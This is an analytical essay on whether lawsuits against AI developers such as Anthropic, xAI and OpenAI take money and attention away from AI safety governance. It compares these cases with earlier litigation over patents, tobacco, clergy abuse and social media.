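Anthropic's largest known legal cost is its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. It paid $300 million in 2025 and owed the other $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that the company's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing. The whole settlement therefore equalled about a fifth of that year's computing costs.

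The threat was much larger when Anthropic agreed to settle. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that the company told the court it felt "inordinate pressure" to avoid a trial that could have cost it as much as $1 trillion. Anthropic had recently raised $13 billion, and the settlement took a noticeable share of that money. But thezvi points out that by mid-2026, less than a year later, Anthropic still had most of the roughly $141 billion it had ever raised. A company with that much cash can pay authors without cutting safety research.

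SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, reports an accrual for lawsuits, which is money a company records as owed when it thinks a loss is probable and can estimate the amount. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, part of its filing to go public, put this accrual at $530 million at the end of 2025. Its first quarterly report, in August, listed $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX's revenue in the quarter covered by that report was $7.81 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

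| Legal cost | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement payments in 2025 | $300 million | 2.4% of its operating expenses that year |
| What Anthropic still owed in June 2026 | $1.2 billion | 0.9% of its cash and short-term investments |
| SpaceX's accrual at the end of 2025 | $530 million | 2.8% of its revenue that year |
| SpaceX's accrual in its August 2026 report | $354 million | 4.5% of one quarter's revenue |

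Much of SpaceX's accrual may have nothing to do with AI. The company doesn't break it down by case, but many of the disputes it describes were inherited with the social network X, formerly Twitter. In one of these, a jury awarded $105 million over a video-sharing patent, and the judge added $67 million in interest. In another, the European Commission fined X and others €120 million over matters such as its blue checkmarks. The suits over sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok, began only in January 2026, so the 2025 figure probably includes little or nothing for them. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes a similar mixture in the August report.

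These figures understate the total cost. Accruals leave out losses that are possible but not probable, and companies often record their own lawyers' fees separately. Anthropic also faces claims from music publishers, Canadian news organisations, Reddit and authors who opted out of the settlement, and it has not estimated what all of these might cost. OpenAI, probably the most heavily sued developer, filed confidentially to go public, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for it. Companies also spend money to avoid lawsuits. According to Deccan Chronicle, OpenAI signed licensing deals with publishers partly for this reason.

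The most relevant comparison would be between spending on lawsuits and spending on safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, and warned that the returns on that spending are unclear. SpaceX reported spending $5.06 billion on AI research and development in 2025 without saying how much of it was for safety. So the public cannot tell whether either company spends more on safety than on lawsuits, or whether spending on lawsuits reduces spending on safety. Regulators could find out by requiring developers to report both.

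### What patent suits suggest about distraction

A lawsuit can change what a company works on even if the company can easily afford the suit. Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2014), a study of patent suits by nonpracticing entities, which own patents but make no products. Companies that settled or lost these suits innovated substantially less afterward. The study found no sign that much of the money reached the original inventors, or that the suits encouraged innovation elsewhere in the industry.

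A critique on a University of Akron blog called a draft of the study "deeply flawed" and predicted that its most notable results would change or disappear if a peer-reviewed journal published it. Management Science published the study five years later, and Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) still concluded that such plaintiffs, on average, behave opportunistically and sue companies with plenty of cash.

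AI developers have cash, and some suits against them may be opportunistic, but the patent study's finding otherwise applies poorly to them. The plaintiffs in that study often had weak claims, so any research the defendants gave up was mostly a loss to society. Megan Garcia and the authors whose books Anthropic pirated, by contrast, complained of real injuries or real copying. Most of Anthropic's settlement also went to authors and publishers, not to their lawyers.

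The result is also hard to apply to safety, because a drop in "innovative activity" at a frontier developer could mean fewer safety researchers or a slower race to build more capable models. The heads of several developers said in 2026 that they wanted a slower race, and someone who fears the race might count the distraction as a benefit. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to compare each company's spending on safety and on capabilities before and after a major suit with spending at similar companies that had not been sued. There are too few frontier developers for that comparison to work well, and plaintiffs have sued nearly all of them.

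The study gives a reason to doubt that a small legal bill proves little distraction. The effect it found came after companies settled or lost, which is a reason to look at how a case ends as well. Musk's suit, which OpenAI won, would not be a good example of this effect.

### Time and attention

#### Executives

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Musk's case against OpenAI went to a three-week trial with hundreds of pieces of evidence and some of the industry's best-known leaders as witnesses. No one has published how many hours these leaders spent on it. An executive who sat through the entire trial would have lost about 6% of a working year, but most witnesses attend for much less time. Preparation and depositions add to this, though lawyers do most of the work.

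The time executives spend on a lawsuit may matter more at an AI developer than at most companies because a handful of people make the safety decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on a "remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" and their rivalries. But without a lawsuit, executives might spend those hours raising money, recruiting staff or selling products rather than working on safety.

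#### Attorneys general

Attorneys general have small technical staffs compared with the companies they investigate, and a large case can occupy lawyers for years. California, Florida and the other states have not made public how many people they have assigned to AI. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 reduced the burden by sharing lawyers. Many of the states that sued tobacco companies in the 1990s went further by hiring private firms that would be paid only if they won.

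Lawsuits compete with governance most directly in California, where only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A lawyer working on the OpenAI case has less time to check whether other developers follow their safety frameworks. However, a lawyer who has spent a year reading OpenAI's test records should be much better at such checks. A state could fund both lawsuits and supervision for far less than the companies spend on a single training run.

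#### Nonprofits

The strongest claim of diversion comes from the four nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026. They say they have had to move resources away from planned work to deal with the harms threatened by the companies' models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. They blame this diversion on the companies' conduct, and the lawsuit is an additional cost.

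The plaintiffs' claim that they diverted resources also supports their standing to sue, which gives them a reason to describe the diversion as large. A judge should therefore ask for budgets and staff records. The claim would help them less in federal court than in the California court where they sued. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose something it dislikes.

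Defending itself can burden a small group more than suing does. Encode and The Midas Project had little choice about responding to OpenAI's subpoenas, whereas the four nonprofits decided that a lawsuit was worth the effort.

#### Press coverage and public feuds

Musk's trial produced a lot of coverage that had little to do with governing AI. Text messages between Sam Altman and a former OpenAI executive inspired memes and parody songs. The judge kept the dangers of AI out of the case as far as she could, so reporters in the courtroom heard mainly about promises, money and character. Protesters outside complained that ordinary people were losing out to billionaires who could not get along.

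But nobody knows what those readers would have read otherwise. If they would have read about SB 53, the trial did some harm. If they would have read about a different celebrity dispute, the trial may have introduced some of them to the question of who should control a powerful AI company. A researcher could compare the number of articles about Musk and Altman with the number about AI bills, before and during the trial. A fall in coverage of the bills would be evidence of diversion. If both rose, the trial probably expanded the audience.

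Public disputes outside court take less effort than lawsuits, since a post can be written in a minute, which also makes them easier to start. Some have been a waste of time, but others have drawn people's attention to policy. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, began over a contract and led many people to ask whether Congress should set limits on military AI.

### Tobacco, the Church and social media

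In *Holding Bishops Accountable* (2008), the law professor Timothy Lytton argues that lawsuits can help regulators and legislators do their work. His main example is sexual abuse by Catholic clergy in the United States. Victims' lawsuits presented the abuse as a failure by bishops as well as a crime by individual priests. They also uncovered Church documents, which gave newspapers new material, and the coverage put pressure on bishops and public officials to act. In 2002, after the Boston Globe published stories based partly on court records, the American bishops adopted a national policy on abuse.

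On this account, lawsuits can create attention rather than use it up, because they give reporters an event to cover and legislators a witness to invite. Lawsuits work best when the institution has hidden something that a court can force it to disclose, as AI developers often have.

Tobacco is the usual example of lawsuits leading to regulation, but the order of events is less tidy than people tend to remember.

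| Year | Lawsuits over tobacco | Rules on tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Smokers begin suing manufacturers | |
| 1965 | | Congress requires warnings on cigarette packets |
| 1970 | | Congress bans cigarette advertising on radio and television |
| 1994 | Mississippi becomes the first state to sue | |
| 1996 | | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims the power to regulate cigarettes |
| 1998 | 46 states reach a national settlement | |
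| 2000 | The Supreme Court rejects the FDA's claim | |
| 2006 | A federal judge finds that the companies deceived the public | |
| 2009 | | Congress gives the FDA the power to regulate tobacco |

Smokers had been suing cigarette manufacturers for a decade before the first federal law requiring warnings on packs, and they had won almost nothing. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and disease did more than their lawsuits to bring about the warnings. Weak early rules on warnings then made lawsuits harder, because companies used the warnings as a defence, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal law barred some claims that manufacturers should have warned smokers better.

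The state suits were more effective. The 1998 settlement limited tobacco advertising, made many internal documents public, required the companies to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, and funded a national foundation to discourage young people from smoking. By funding the foundation, the settlement added to the resources available for public policy.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 11 years after the states settled with the tobacco companies. The settlement may have let Congress put off a proper law by making the problem seem solved, although Congress had already failed to pass a comprehensive tobacco bill earlier in 1998. The 2009 act is better evidence that the lawsuits helped, because its findings cite a federal judge's 2006 ruling that the companies were still marketing to young people.

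Lawsuits can also provoke laws that protect the industry being sued. American cities began suing gun makers in 1998, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that shields the makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. AI companies might ask for a similar law if juries start to award very large sums.

Lawsuits and laws on social media developed at about the same time. In autumn 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Families began filing suits over social media addiction in early 2022, and a federal bill to protect children online followed within weeks. That September, California passed a law on the design of online services for children, but a judge blocked it a year later. A large group of states sued Meta in October 2023.

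Other countries legislated without waiting for an American verdict. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and Australia set a minimum age for social media in 2024. In the United States, the Senate passed a children's online safety bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The main limits on Meta's treatment of American teenagers came from its August 2026 settlement with states. Legislatures that were willing to act therefore did not need lawsuits, which achieved the most in the United States, where Congress was unwilling to act.

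### AI suits and AI laws in order

The same comparison for AI covers only about two years, and most of the cases are still pending.

| Date | Lawsuits | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| January 2025 | | A California senator introduces SB 243, on companion chatbots |
| June 2025 | A judge rules on Anthropic's use of books | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, on frontier models |
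| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53, on frontier models. Two US senators introduce the AI LEAD Act, on liability |
| October 2025 | | California enacts SB 243. US senators introduce the GUARD Act, on children and chatbots |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act. President Trump orders a campaign against state AI laws |
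| January to March 2026 | Women, children and the city of Baltimore sue over Grok's images | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| July 2026 | | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | |
| November 2026 | Four nonprofits and California sue | |

#### Laws that owe something to lawsuits

Lawsuits clearly influenced the laws about chatbots and children. Garcia's suit helped to produce SB 243, which she also campaigned for. The law requires companion chatbots to have a plan for dealing with users who mention suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also allows people injured by a violation to sue for at least $1,000 each time. It came too late for the families who had already sued, but it gives later ones a cause of action that Garcia did not have.

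The federal bills followed a similar path. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, the same month Garcia testified to the Senate about her case. The sponsors of the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from AI companions, announced it alongside parents who said chatbots had harmed their children. Neither bill had become law by late 2026.

It is harder to say whether the suits caused these bills or both resulted from the same tragedies. Parents can testify without suing, but a complaint organises the evidence in a document that reporters can quote, and a judge who refuses to dismiss it signals to legislators that the accusations are serious.

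#### Laws with other origins

The laws on frontier models developed separately. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, a month before Garcia sued. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. The RAISE Act passed New York's legislature before the Raine family sued, when no one had yet brought a major suit over catastrophic risk that legislators could have cited.

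This could support a narrower version of the complaint, that lawsuits may direct legislators towards harms that already have victims and away from disasters that have not yet happened. Yet California enacted SB 243, on chatbots, and SB 53, on frontier models, within about two weeks of each other, so work on the first did not prevent the second. Congress passed neither kind of law, so it is hard to argue that one displaced the other there.

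Officials have also acted alongside private plaintiffs, whose suits had no visible effect on the officials' willingness to act. After Grok made 3 million sexualised images, by one group of researchers' estimate, US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Alphabet remove Grok and X from their app stores, and authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California opened investigations, according to The Jerusalem Post.

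#### Lawsuits as a reason to wait

Copyright is the clearest case in which a pending lawsuit has become a reason not to legislate. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law, which said that courts should decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work and that Congress should not interfere. Six months later the Justice Department urged the judge in the New York Times case to side with OpenAI. The administration could therefore support the companies without asking members of Congress to vote against authors.

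A more general argument for waiting is that existing law is enough. The R Street Institute recommends relying on consumer protection, civil rights, contract and other general laws when AI causes problems, rather than on new liability rules. This is somewhat at odds with its criticism of litigation as slow and wasteful, because enforcing those laws usually requires a lawsuit.

Lawsuits can delay legislation when officials want to avoid a difficult vote or expect a legal outcome they favor. There is less evidence of this in AI safety. Boston 25 News reports that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 stress the need to regulate AI, even though more suits were pending than ever.

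### What the same people would have done otherwise

Whether a lawsuit has taken attention or resources from governance depends on what its participants would have done without it. Critics often compare a suit with an expert regulator that doesn't exist. Even Wilf-Townsend, who wants legislators to depend less on courts, expects the Supreme Court to make it harder to experiment with independent agencies. If nothing would realistically take a suit's place, even a slow and expensive one may be worthwhile.

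Musk's case probably took little away from governance. If he had not spent the money on lawyers, he would most likely have spent it on xAI or another of his companies. He still supported regulation while suing, and publicly backed SB 1047 three weeks after he filed. OpenAI, which was worth $852 billion by the end of the trial, could easily pay its own lawyers. The case mainly took up some weeks of OpenAI's leaders' time and a lot of public attention, but it also put documents on the public record that Florida later used.

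The authors' suit against Anthropic cost more money, but probably not much of it came from safety. If Anthropic spent 10% of its budget on safety (an invented figure) and paid the $1.5 billion by cutting everything in proportion, safety would have lost $150 million over about two years. But Anthropic easily raised more money, so it would not have needed to make those cuts. Most of the authors and their lawyers would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

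Lawyers for California's attorney general could have spent their time enforcing SB 53 or the 2025 agreement with OpenAI. But a suit under older law was probably the best tool they had, because neither SB 53 nor the agreement fits the Hugging Face attack well. The case would be harder to justify if it lasted years while other developers' incident reports went unread.

The trade-off is greatest for the four nonprofits, whose staff already work on AI policy. Some of them would otherwise be lobbying, doing research or helping families. Their request for a freeze on new models will probably fail, and a new Congress that is more interested in regulation takes office in January 2027. An hour with a congressional committee that month may be more useful than an hour on a brief. The suit could still be worthwhile if it gives the committee evidence that is hard to get elsewhere, but if the judge dismisses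 the case before discovery, the nonprofits will have gained mainly publicity.
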